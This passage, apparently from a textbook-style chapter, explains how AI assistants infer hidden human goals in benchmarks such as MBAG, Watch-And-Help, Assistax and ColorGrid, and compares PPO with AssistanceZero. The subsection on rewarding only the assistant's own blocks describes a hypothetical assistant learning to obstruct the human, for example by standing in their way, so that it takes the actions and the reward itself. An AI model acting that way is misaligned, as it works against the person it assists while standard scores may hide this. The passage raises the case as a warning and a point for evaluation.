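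The assistant needs the most specific information to place decorations. If a person likes to put one odd-coloured block above the door, the walls and roof won't reveal its colour. The assistant's probability for any one type of block may never rise above one half, in which case it should leave the decoration to the person.

A designer can make early help easier or harder by changing the rules. In the version of MBAG with scarce blocks, players collect blocks from a supply at the side of the grid, so an assistant could always be useful by fetching blocks and handing them over, without knowing what house the person was building. Laidlaw and colleagues gave both players unlimited blocks in their experiments, which removes this option and makes the assistant depend more on inferring the person's goal.

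### Chores in a simulated apartment

Simulated households fall between the grids and MBAG in their number of goals. In Watch-And-Help, an early benchmark of this kind, a helper first watches a recorded demonstration and then works with the person towards the same goal in a new environment. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of such research, describes this as verifying understanding through collaboration. Watch-And-Help resembles the reward-learning design because the helper can infer the goal before it has to help.

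Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration. In their version, Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has to work out the chore while the person is doing it. Both agents see the entire apartment, and only the person knows the goal, which states how many of which objects should end up where. The helper is not told which kind of chore it is either. There are five kinds:

| Chore | Possible goals | What varies |
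|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 12 | One to three places, the type of glass, which table |
| Load the dishwasher | 315 | Three to seven items drawn from four types |
| Stock the fridge | 315 | Three to seven items drawn from four types |
| Prepare a meal | 18 | One to three portions, cupcake or pudding, one of three places |
| Get snacks | 1 | Nothing |

That makes 661 goals. A computer can easily store a probability for each, but to judge whether an action fits a goal, it must predict what a person with that goal would do, and planning for all 661 at every step takes too long. Puig and colleagues' method, NOPA, uses a neural network to suggest 20 likely goals. A planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each, and the helper discards a prediction when the person does something not in it. When no predictions are left, or after 15 steps, the network suggests another 20 goals.

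The person's actions reveal the goal gradually. In one episode, the person wants to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person is walking towards the dishwasher, so the helper stops considering chores that involve the apples and salmon nearby. At step 8 the person picks up a fork, which suggests setting a table for at least one, and the helper goes to get a plate. At step 10 the person heads for the kitchen table, which shows which table to set. The number of places becomes clear only later, as the person fetches more things.

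The helper can be useful before it is sure of the goal, because it looks for intermediate steps that many of the predicted plans share. If someone has picked up two forks and might be heading for either table, the helper can hand them a plate instead of guessing which table to put it on. If the helper picks up something nobody needs, it can also put it back. Without that option, helpers caused 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

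Puig and colleagues measure help as a speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with the helper, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal averaged a speedup of 1.29, which would cut a chore from 100 steps to about 44. In two apartments that had not appeared in training, NOPA outperformed the other methods that were not given the goal. When ten people replaced the simulated person, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, and NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person. But with only ten test episodes, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

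Researchers still use the benchmark. *MindZero* (2026) describes it as harder than a gridworld, partly because it has a larger goal space and longer episodes, and because the helper cannot observe the whole home. Puig and colleagues had left partial observability for future work. Hiding what is in the cupboards is more realistic, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the helper may have failed either to guess that the person wanted plates or to find them.

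A household test can hide a person's abilities as well as their goals. Watch-And-Help and its online successor give the person and the helper the same physical abilities, but in *Smart Help* (2024), the helper has to infer both what the person can do and what they want. Someone who can't reach a high shelf needs different help from someone who can, even if both are making the same meal.

### A partner with unknown habits

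Assistax is a set of simulated care tasks in which a robot arm helps a person who may have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presented three tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, and lifting a weak arm into a comfortable position. The 2026 version adds feeding and tooth brushing. The person and the robot share a reward, as in an assistance game. In the scratching task, the reward is highest when the robot presses near the itch with a force of 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres per second.

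The person is a simulated humanoid that can move its arm or its head, depending on the task. Hinckeldey and colleagues train it together with a robot, then keep the humanoid's policy and discard the robot's. They repeated this with different disabilities and preferences to get 630 partners for each task. The preferences concern how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves, and how often it breaks contact and touches the person again.

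The robot can see the goal, because its observations include the distance to whatever it has to reach, such as an itch or the person's mouth. When the person has preferences, the robot also receives a list of them. It doesn't know how this particular person will move. In the notation of the assistance game, the robot observes the goal, θ, but not the person's policy, π_H. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with a new partner.

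In the hardest test, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained a robot with the five partners that cared most about speed and tested it with the other 625. It scored clearly worse with the new partners, almost entirely because it did not adapt to their preferences. The robot could read those preferences without having to infer them, but it had not learned how to act on preferences so unlike the ones in training. The gap shrank considerably when they trained it with more partners or chose the training partners at random.

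With 1,024 copies running in parallel on a graphics processor, the simulated washing task ran 412 times as fast as the same task in Assistive Gym, an older simulator. The comparison favors the newer simulator because Assistive Gym ran a single copy on an ordinary processor. A complete training run of 40 million steps took about 20 minutes instead of about 8.3 hours. Hinckeldey and colleagues call this 25-fold difference indicative rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

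In the 2025 version, the best baseline algorithms, both variants of PPO, reached 83 per cent of the theoretical maximum for scratching, 36 per cent for lifting the arm and 11 per cent for washing. The maximum is unattainable because it assumes a perfect score at every step, including while the robot is still moving to reach the person. The robot can see the goal, so uncertainty about it can't explain the low scores.

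The tasks also don't seem to need much cooperation. When Hinckeldey and colleagues paired robots with humanoids from other teams, they found only a few groups with incompatible strategies, and in the lifting task the humanoid contributed little to success. In the 2026 version, networks with memory did no better than networks given only the current observation, and did worse with one of the algorithms. This is weak evidence that the past contained little that the robot needed, because networks with memory are also harder to train.

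To turn Assistax into an assistance problem with a hidden goal, a designer would have to remove the preferences from the robot's observations and get the humanoids to reveal them through their behavior. The humanoids trained with robots that already knew their preferences, so they had no reason to learn to show them. If a humanoid moves its arm the same way whether it likes a light touch or a firm one, the robot can't learn its preference by watching it. The designer could retrain the humanoids with robots that don't know the preferences, or build in a reaction to the wrong touch, such as pulling the arm away.

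## Reinforcement learning with memory alone

The most direct way to train an assistant for a game like MBAG is to treat the game as an ordinary POMDP and run a general-purpose learning algorithm on it. The assistant is a neural network with memory that plays many episodes with a simulated human and learns from the rewards. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into it or gives it a list of goals. This is called model-free reinforcement learning because the network doesn't have to predict what the human or the world will do next.

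### How a memory could come to hold a belief

At each step, a recurrent network combines its previous memory m, which is a list of numbers, with the new observation o:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Further layers turn mₜ into a probability for each action. A common choice for f is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep.

In principle, the memory only needs to hold the current state and the belief about the goal, and updating a belief can be very simple. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

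log b′(θ) = log b(θ) + log π_H(a | s, θ) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every goal. In the earlier example of the tower and the wall, each stacked block adds log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, to the log-odds of a tower. A memory that goes up by 0.98 with every stacked block therefore holds the exact belief. Even a linear recurrent network, which only multiplies its memory by fixed weights and adds the new input, can keep a running total like this. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ability of linear networks to track a hidden state to explain why they do well on POMDPs.

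Learning the 0.98 is the hard part, because in MBAG the right number depends on the action, its location and the blocks around it, and the network can learn it only from the reward. Suppose the memory happens to respond slightly to stone blocks, and the assistant places stone a little more often after the human has used it. If this earns more reward, training strengthens both the memory's response and the tendency to place stone. But if the assistant never places blocks, its memory has no effect on the reward, so training does not improve it.

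### One cycle of training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for MBAG with PPO, which repeats the following cycle.

1. Draw the goals. The program runs 256 copies of the game, and each copy draws a house at random from the training set whenever an episode starts.
2. Play. At each step, the human model sees the house and picks an action, while the assistant samples an action from its current policy without seeing the house. The program records 64 steps from each copy, or 16,384 in all, with their rewards.
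3. Score the actions. The network has a second output, the value, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. PPO compares this estimate with what actually happened after each action. The difference is the action's advantage, Â.
4. Update the network. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It then discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

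If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the update increases the average of

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · Â ),

where clip limits ρ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier brings no further gain, which stops one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

Memory complicates the update. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO then has to train on whole segments of play, each with the memory it started from, instead of on single steps in random order. With 64-step segments, training can connect a reward to a clue at most 64 steps earlier, although the memory itself can last much longer.

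### Early successes with people

Deep reinforcement learning had already helped people with hidden goals in much smaller tasks. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot fires a spacecraft's engines to land at a particular spot. The copilot can't see which spot that is. It receives the state of the craft and the pilot's current command, and uses deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each possible action. The copilot discards the actions with low estimates and carries out the remaining action closest to the pilot's command.

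The copilot needs no list of possible goals. In training, it gets a reward for things that are always desirable, such as not crashing, and the pilot can also signal at the end whether the attempt succeeded. In a study with twelve people, the copilot substantially increased successful landings and reduced crashes. Four people also tried the method with a real quadrotor, which they had to land on a small pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. Reddy, Dragan and Levine explain that the copilot had the pad's location but not the pilot's choice of object, while the pilot saw only the view from the quadrotor and had trouble finding the pad.

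This kind of copilot needs little memory, because the pilot's latest command is a good clue to the goal. It can also pass the command on unchanged when it has nothing to add. An assistant in MBAG has to choose its own actions, and its only safe default is to do nothing.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, studied a task that does need memory. Two players, a simulated human and an assistant, have ten steps on a 5×5 grid to collect objects of one kind, such as lemons, and avoid the other kind, such as plums. Only the simulated human knows which of the two kinds to collect. An object disappears when either player reaches it, and both players then receive +1 if it was the right kind and −1 otherwise. Both players are networks with LSTMs, and they learn together by deep Q-learning.

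These are the average joint rewards in two versions of the game:

| Assistant | Human moves freely | Each human move costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| With memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| No assistant | 4.0 | 1.2 |

When moving carried a high penalty, the human often revealed the goal with a single step, or by standing still, and the assistant did nearly all the collecting. In another version, each player could see only the neighbouring squares, and the assistant knew the goal in half the episodes. When it didn't know whether to collect an object, it learned to move into the human's view. The human then came one step closer if the object was worth collecting. The players learned to ask and answer questions in this way even though the reward was only for collecting objects.

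Woodward and colleagues then replaced the simulated human with ten people, using assistants trained on images of the grid. People scored 3.8 on average by themselves and 4.2 with an assistant, compared with 4.6 for an assistant and its original partner. In 12 per cent of the games, the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. In the other games, people scored 4.7, so the assistants worked well with new partners once they had identified the goal. But training on images was unreliable, and 64 per cent of training runs collapsed even with the more stable of two algorithms.

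### PPO in the Minecraft game

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their PPO assistants on 1,000 episodes with new houses. The human model, which imitates recorded players, was the same in training and testing. Each assistant after the first includes the changes in the rows above it:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
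| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra loss for placing blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

The assistant with memory helped very little. The best one saved the human nine actions out of 200, and it needed a changed reward and an extra loss to do so. The extra loss compares each block the assistant places with the block that belongs there, if there is one, so even a block of the wrong type provides some information. This loss fades out over the first two million steps.

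An appendix lists 21 other or repeated combinations of these changes, ten of them with memory. None of the ten built more than 0.8 per cent of the house. The worst of the 21 scored −14.4 per cent, meaning it did more damage than building. One of the 21 seems to have the same set-up as the assistant that built 3.5 per cent, but it scored 0.0, so differences of two or three points in the table may be mostly chance variation between training runs.

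Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training PPO's network to predict the house, which should push its memory towards a useful belief. But adding this loss to the best assistant reduced its share of the house from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. So a network trained directly to recognize the goal can still fail to learn what to do about it.

Removing the memory made PPO slightly better in MBAG. Memory is less necessary there than in the fruit-collecting game, where objects vanish and only memory can preserve the evidence of what the human took. In MBAG, the half-built house records the human's choices, and the assistant can see who last changed each block. But this record is incomplete, and Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, stops being useful without its memory. PPO therefore probably failed to learn to use information that would have helped it.

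When PPO has access to the plan and builds alone, it completes 96 per cent of a house in five minutes and 99 per cent in ten. The people in the study had completed 80 per cent after ten minutes. PPO's result rules out the thousands of possible actions as the main obstacle. However, it doesn't fully isolate the effect of hiding the goal, because this builder also had no partner and trained for much longer. An assistant that knew the goal and trained with the same human model for the same number of steps would have been a better comparison.

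### Why the assistant learns to do nothing

A block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, and p is very small for an untrained assistant. Suppose that half the empty locations within reach should contain a block, and that the assistant chooses at random among the nine types other than air. Then p is 1/18, and placing a block earns about −0.89 on average. Even if a block of the wrong type in the right place earned 0, the average would be 1/18 − 1/2, or about −0.44. Doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant first learns to stop building.

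The assistant would do better to learn to build only where the human's actions have made the right block clear, but this is much harder to learn from the rewards because they are noisy. An assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time earns 0.4 per block on average, but each block earns either +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

The human's rewards add more noise, since both players receive the total reward. As a rough illustration, suppose the human places a correct block at 200 random steps out of 1,500. With a discount factor of 0.95, the human's future rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.1, slightly more than the reward for one correct block. Subtracting the value estimate can remove the average of these rewards but not their random variation. So the assistant's estimated advantage may be negative for a good block placed just before the human pauses, or positive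 for a bad block placed just before the human finishes a wall.

Averaging over more data would reduce this noise if the assistant kept trying to build. But PPO learns from the assistant's recent play, so the less the assistant builds, the fewer examples it gets of building at the right moment. Its memory also stops mattering, because an assistant that always stands still doesn't need to know what the human wants. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to counter this with a large bonus for random behaviour early in training. With the shared reward, the assistant still ended up moving around, standing still, or repeatedly placing and breaking the same block.

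### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

Rewarding the assistant only for its own building removes the human's part of the noise, but the assistant then no longer maximizes the joint return J. The policy that gets the most reward is therefore not necessarily the best response to the human.

Suppose ten blocks remain, and the assistant could place four while the human places six. The shared reward is 10 however they divide the work. If the assistant is rewarded only for its own blocks, it earns 4 when the human carries on, but could earn 10 by keeping the human away. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant may learn to stop the human from acting so that it can take the same actions itself. In Minecraft, it might stand in the human's way. Under the new reward, the assistant also gets no credit for making the human's work easier, unless that involves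 placing or breaking the right blocks.

They don't report that their assistant obstructed anyone, and it built only 7.2 per cent of the house, so it was far from taking over. But a stronger algorithm would be better at finding a strategy that obstructs the human. The usual scores might not reveal the obstruction, since a human who can't reach the house takes fewer actions and the assistant builds a larger share. Ruling this out would require comparing the total amount built with what the human could build alone, and looking at what the human was trying to do when the assistant got in the way.

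### Three colours and a changing goal

*ColorGrid* (2025) shows that PPO can fail for similar reasons in a much simpler game than MBAG, with only three possible goals. A leader and a follower move around a 32×32 grid in which a tenth of the squares contain a block in one of three colours, such as red, green and blue. Only the leader knows which colour is right, and the right colour has about a 2 per cent chance of changing at each step, so it changes once every 48 steps on average. Both players receive the reward when either collects a block, and a new block of the same colour then appears elsewhere.

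ColorGrid's designers used independent PPO, in which each player learns with its own copy of PPO and treats the other as part of the environment. In one experiment, they first trained a leader, fixed its policy, and then trained a follower with an LSTM. They varied only the reward for a block of the right colour:

| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
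|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the right colour often and wrong ones less often |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

The follower paid attention to the leader only when a random block was worth nothing on average. If random blocks were worth collecting, it never learned to be selective, and if they lowered its reward on average, it stopped collecting blocks before it could learn that the leader's choices were informative.

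A hand-written follower that goes for the last colour the leader collected scored much better than all three. It needs to remember only one of three colours, so the problem doesn't require a sophisticated belief. But these comparisons used only one random seed for each trained follower, so the exact scores may not be reliable.

The same pattern may help explain why the fruit-collecting assistants succeeded. The best joint score in that game was just under 5, which suggests that about half of the ten objects were the right kind. Picking one up at random would then not have lowered the score on average, as in the middle row of the table, whereas building at random in MBAG lowers it substantially.

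Hiding the goal isn't even necessary for PPO to fail. In another experiment, *ColorGrid*'s designers told both players the right colour and trained them together for 80 million steps, with a reward of +1 for the right colour and −1 for the others. They tried two aids. One was an extra loss for predicting the right colour, and the other was a penalty that started at zero and rose to its full size between steps 4 million and 10 million. The joint rewards over 128 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

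| | Full penalty from the start | Penalty phased in |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction loss | −1.0 | 32.8 |
| Prediction loss | −0.7 | 48.8 |

When the full penalty applied from the start, the players learned to avoid all blocks, even though they could see which colour was right. Phasing in the penalty gave them time to learn what each colour was worth. The prediction loss helped too, presumably because it made the network represent the right colour clearly enough for the policy to use it. Doubling the weight of this loss made the results worse.

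These aids did not solve the version with a hidden goal. When the leader and follower trained together, the one that learned faster took the blocks near the other, which then had little chance to earn a positive reward. ColorGrid added a penalty for staying close together. The follower then explored while wrong blocks carried no penalty, but it stopped collecting blocks once the penalty for wrong ones rose. Extra rewards for approaching the right blocks didn't fix this. Players that had first trained with full information did better than players trained from scratch.

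The leader's changing goal doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Scores were similar when the goal stayed the same throughout an episode and when it changed at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the steps.

### A limit of the method or of the training?

The experiments had very different amounts of training. For the first and last two rows, multiplying the number of updates by the amount of play in each gives these totals:

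| Experiment | Possible goals | Steps of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit collecting from images | 2 | 40 million |
| ColorGrid with a known goal | 3 | 80 million |
| PPO building known houses in MBAG | about 10⁴⁰⁰ | 32 million |
| PPO assisting with hidden houses in MBAG | about 10⁴⁰⁰ | 4.9 million |

The PPO assistants in MBAG had less than a sixth as much training as the builder that could see the plan. They trained for 4.9 million steps, which is only about 3,300 full-length episodes of 1,500 steps each. Woodward and colleagues used four million episodes, though of only ten steps each, to teach their assistants two possible goals. PPO may therefore be able to do better than the MBAG result.

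On the other hand, AssistanceZero became useful in the same game after 8.2 million steps, although it also reuses old data and simulates possible futures before each action. ColorGrid's players still collected nothing after 80 million steps when wrong blocks carried the full penalty from the start. More of the same training seems unlikely to help an assistant that has stopped building, because it will mostly collect data about standing still. A fairer test would train PPO in MBAG for at least 32 million steps, phase in the penalty for wrong blocks as ColorGrid did, and use several seeds to check whether small gains are real.

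A larger memory is another possible remedy. A Transformer-XL, for example, stores its activations from earlier steps and can look back at them, instead of compressing the whole past into one fixed-size memory. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* says that a Transformer-XL with small changes trains reliably in reinforcement learning. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* describes transformers as having had a more modest effect on reinforcement learning than on supervised learning. MBAG's recurrent network already had a fair amount of memory, with 64 values at each of 1,100 locations in each of its two memory layers.

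Training the memory may also matter less than one might expect. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave recurrent networks random weights, froze the part that updates the memory, and trained only the layers around it. In one of their PPO agents, this cut the number of trainable weights from about 1.39 million to 0.60 million. The frozen networks could recall information after hundreds of steps, and they matched fully trained ones on most of the tasks, which included games, continuous control and learning from images. Apparently, a random memory preserves enough of the past for later layers to extract the relevant information.

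If this carries over to assistance, a bigger memory won't help much while the assistant has no incentive to use it. But remembering a cue is easier than adding up many weak clues about a goal. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which agents with frozen memories failed at counting tasks, and a belief requires keeping a running total. So Wang and colleagues' result makes memory a less likely explanation for PPO's failure in MBAG, but doesn't rule it out.

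Designers can also give the policy a belief about the user's goal as an input, so that it doesn't have to form one in memory. The PPO policy in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) receives the current probability of each goal along with its other observations, and only has to decide how strongly to blend the machine's control with the user's. Reddy and colleagues had a similar option for tasks with a known list of goals, where a separate LSTM predicted the goal and passed its prediction to the copilot. The policy then doesn't have to discover from rewards alone that there is a goal to infer, but somebody has to supply the goals and train the predictor.

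## Predicting the goal and planning with the prediction

AssistanceZero trains its own goal predictor and doesn't need a list of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues developed it after PPO failed in MBAG. They suspected that PPO struggled because it had to learn what the human wanted and how to act on it at the same time, from the same noisy reward. In AssistanceZero, a neural network learns to predict the finished house from what has happened so far, and a search uses the prediction to choose actions.

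### What AlphaZero's search is missing

The search comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. Before each move, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate possible continuations. A simulation starts from the current position, follows moves that have looked good so far, and stops at the first position the search has not yet reached. A neural network then estimates how good that position is and which moves are worth trying from there. The search adds the position's estimated value to the running average of every move that led to it. Moves with higher averages get more simulations, and AlphaZero favours the moves that got the most.

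The network also learns from the search. Looking ahead usually gives a better choice than the network's first suggestion, so training shifts the suggestion towards that choice. The next search then starts from better suggestions.

To simulate a step, AlphaZero needs the next position and its reward, which the rules of chess supply. In an assistance POMDP, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ, so AssistanceZero predicts the human's action and the goal. The training program could supply the true θ, because it sampled the house itself. But a search given θ would plan as though the assistant could see the house, so its plans would never include waiting for a clue.

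### One network with four outputs

The network receives everything the assistant can see in the game, and the time. Its layers combine the information at each location with that of its neighbours, and two of them are LSTM layers. Four small sets of further layers, called heads, then produce different outputs from the same internal summary:

- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
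- the value head estimates the discounted shared reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for each location, a probability for each of the ten block types in the finished house;
- the human-action head gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

The goal head replaces Bayes' rule, which would need a separate probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It learns from many half-built houses paired with their plans. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a perfectly trained goal head would output the exact Bayesian probability for each block.

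### How goal uncertainty enters the search

At each step of a simulation, AssistanceZero does the following.

1. Choose the assistant action a with the highest score Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Q is the average value that a has had in earlier simulations, rescaled so that the best value seen at this point is 1 and the worst is 0. The second part favours actions that the policy head recommends and that the search has seldom tried. N(a) counts the simulations that took a from here, N is the total for all actions, and c is a constant, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1.
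2. Draw a human action from the human-action head.
3. Apply the rules of the game to both actions to get the next state, and add the actions and the new state to the history. This gives a longer, imagined history h′.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goals:

R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′).

The simulation continues until it reaches a history the search has not visited before. The network takes that history as input and produces new outputs from all four heads. The search then passes the value estimate and the rewards collected along the way back to the earlier actions.

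The goal prediction therefore changes during a simulation. If the imagined human puts down a stone block, the network treats this as part of the history and adjusts its prediction, just as it would after a real action. This lets the search account for what the assistant may learn later. By contrast, POMCP, an older version of Monte Carlo tree search for POMDPs, draws one complete hidden state at the start of each simulation and keeps it to the end.

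### One decision at a small wall

Suppose a person and an assistant are building a stone wall, and the episode has two steps left. The wall is two blocks long and two blocks high. Two locations above it, L and R, are empty, and the person is standing beside L. A third empty location, E, is at the far end of the wall, out of the person's reach. The goal head assigns a probability of 0.6 to stone and 0.4 to air at each of these three locations. The human-action head assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person putting stone at L and 0.5 to the person walking away.

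Placing stone at R or E has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so an assistant that considers only the next reward can't choose between them. But the person is about to reveal whether the wall has a third row. The probability of stone at R will rise to 0.95 if they put stone at L and fall to 0.25 if they walk away. Neither action changes the probability of stone at E.

| Assistant's action now | Reward now | Best next step if the person builds at L | Best next step if the person walks away | Total |
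|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone at R | 0.2 | Stone at E: 0.2 | Break the block at R: 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Stone at E | 0.2 | Stone at R: 0.9 | Nothing: 0 | 0.63 |
| Wait | 0 | Stone at R: 0.9 | Stone at E: 0.2 | 0.52 |

The total is the reward now plus 0.95 times the average of the two possible next rewards. It leaves out the reward for the person's own block, which is the same in every row. The assistant should build at E first and leave R until it has more information.

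Suppose the policy head initially favours the wrong action, giving R a probability of 0.5, E 0.3 and waiting 0.2. If every simulation returned exactly the totals in the table, the scoring rule would send 17 of 20 simulations to E, two to R and one to waiting. AssistanceZero turns these counts into probabilities by raising each to the power 1.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1, which gives E about 0.95. Training then moves the policy head towards 0.95 for E.

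The real search is noisier because it draws the human's actions at random. It also chooses the type of action first, such as placing or breaking, and then the location and the block, because otherwise the thousands of ways to place a block would each get too few simulations.

In the same example, the formula in step 4 makes the reward estimate needlessly noisy. It uses the prediction made after the human's imagined action, so the assistant's stone at R scores 0.9 in half the simulations and −0.5 in the other half, for an average of 0.2. In MBAG, each player's action earns a separate part of the reward, so AssistanceZero scores the assistant's part with the prediction made before the human's action, which gives 0.2 every time. This doesn't change the average because the assistant can't see the goal, so its choice of action contains no new information about it.

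The human's part still needs the later prediction. Stone at L is worth only 0.2 under the earlier one, but a person who can see the plan and puts stone there is almost certainly right, so the block should count for nearly 1.

Planning ahead matters less when there is more time. If the episode lasted long enough to finish or undo everything, the three totals would all lie between 0.61 and 0.63, because the assistant could break a wrong block and recover the lost point. *MindZero* tests helpers in a small building task on a grid, where the trade-off is harsher. A helper that infers the goal late has little left to help with, and one that commits early to the wrong goal can receive a large penalty.

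### What separate predictions leave out

The goal head predicts each block separately, so its output can't show how blocks depend on each other. Suppose it gives stone a probability of 0.5 at both L and R. The plan might have either a full third row or none at all, or the two locations might be independent. The output is the same in both cases.

This doesn't harm MBAG's reward estimate, which needs only the separate probabilities. The difference matters for planning, because a block at L gives a lot of information about R in the first case and none in the second. The network can still capture this by changing its prediction for R once the history includes a block at L. But it must do this correctly for histories that exist only in the search, and the current probabilities don't show whether it will.

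With other rewards, separate probabilities would give wrong answers. Suppose a double door counts only if both halves are correct, and the plan is equally likely to have two oak halves or two birch halves. Two oak halves are correct half the time, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives one quarter. A coding assistant would have the same problem if its reward required a program to pass every test.

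One alternative is to assign probabilities to larger descriptions of what the person wants. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model maintains a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, so a single sentence can express the requirement that both halves of the door match.

### The five-part loss

Laidlaw and colleagues train all four heads together. For each recorded step, the loss is

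L = KL(π_search ‖ π) + 0.01 · (V̂ − G)² − 3 · log p̂(θ | h) + λ · KL(p̂(θ | h) ‖ p̂_old(θ)) − log p̂(a_H | h).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

The policy term trains the policy head to match the search's choices, as in AlphaZero. The value term compares the value estimate V̂ with G, the discounted shared reward that followed. G includes the human's rewards and is as noisy here as it was for PPO, but this term has a weight of only 0.01.

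The goal term scores the goal head's prediction against the real plan. At a location where the goal head gave the correct block a probability of 0.95, −log p̂ is about 0.05, and if the probability was 0.05, −log p̂ is about 3. The training program, unlike the assistant, has access to the plan, so it can check the prediction at all 1,100 locations after every step. The last term scores the prediction of the human's next action in the same way.

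The remaining term, weighted by λ, addresses the goal head's tendency to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, which Laidlaw and colleagues noticed in training. The training settings suggest that the goal head overfits because the network trains on too few houses at a time. As with PPO, each round of training adds 64 steps from each of 256 games, so a full episode spans about 23 rounds. The network trains on a store of the latest 262,144 steps, which is 16 rounds of play. If most episodes run for hundreds of steps, the store covers only a few hundred houses at a time, and the program uses each step about four times on average. The goal head can therefore lower its loss by memorizing those houses instead of learning how houses usually continue.

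To counter this, the program stores the prediction the goal head made when each step first happened, p̂_old, and penalizes later predictions for moving away from it. The network had not yet trained on that step, so the old prediction couldn't have relied on memorizing it. The penalty's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 30 during training, which leaves the goal head free to change while its early predictions are still poor.

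Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent, and the human needed 167 actions instead of 154. Each share has a margin of error of about five points, so the term probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much. Memory makes a much clearer difference, since the assistant's share was −0.6 per cent without the LSTM layers.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* instead uses the reward to train both the belief and the policy. In principle, the network can then focus on the differences between goals that matter for helping. AssistanceZero trains its goal head to predict irrelevant and crucial blocks with equal weight, but the head learns from correct answers rather than a noisy reward.

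PPO did no better when Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal-prediction loss similar to AssistanceZero's, so good predictions alone don't explain AssistanceZero's success. Its search makes a prediction much easier to act on. If a block is right with probability 0.7, the search immediately calculates its average reward as +0.4, while PPO has to learn that average from noisy rewards.

### Results with the simulated human

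Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with the same human model and the same kind of unseen houses as PPO:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With the assistant, the human did 21 per cent less building work, and more of the house got finished. If the two players' shares add up to the total, the human built 52.8 per cent of the house, down from 70.8 per cent when working alone. So about 18 of the assistant's 27 percentage points replaced work the human would have done anyway, and the other nine added to how much of the house got built.

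In the last row, the assistant draws its actions directly from the policy head without simulating anything. It does just as well, so the policy head had already learned whatever the search could add at test time. Running the assistant this way also takes little computation, and the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* recommend it for computers without a graphics processor.

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that AssistanceZero doesn't beat PPO simply by using more computation when it acts. That is right for the test, but AssistanceZero used far more computation than PPO in training. It ran 100 simulations for each of its 8.2 million steps, or about 800 million in all, while PPO ran none. A comparison with equal training computation would show how much of AssistanceZero's advantage comes from the method.

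The result also doesn't show that search is unnecessary, because the policy head learned from search throughout training. The test-time search used only 20 simulations per action, roughly the number an older graphics card can run at the speed of the game. A longer search might improve on the policy head.

These results also do not show whether the assistant benefits from planning for what it will learn. A simpler assistant could use the same goal head and always place or break the block with the highest expected immediate reward, moving closer if it is out of reach. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report this comparison. The simpler assistant might do nearly as well in a game where episodes are long and mistakes are easy to undo. If so, most of AssistanceZero's advantage would come from predicting the house and converting the prediction into actions.

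### Against assistants that imitate

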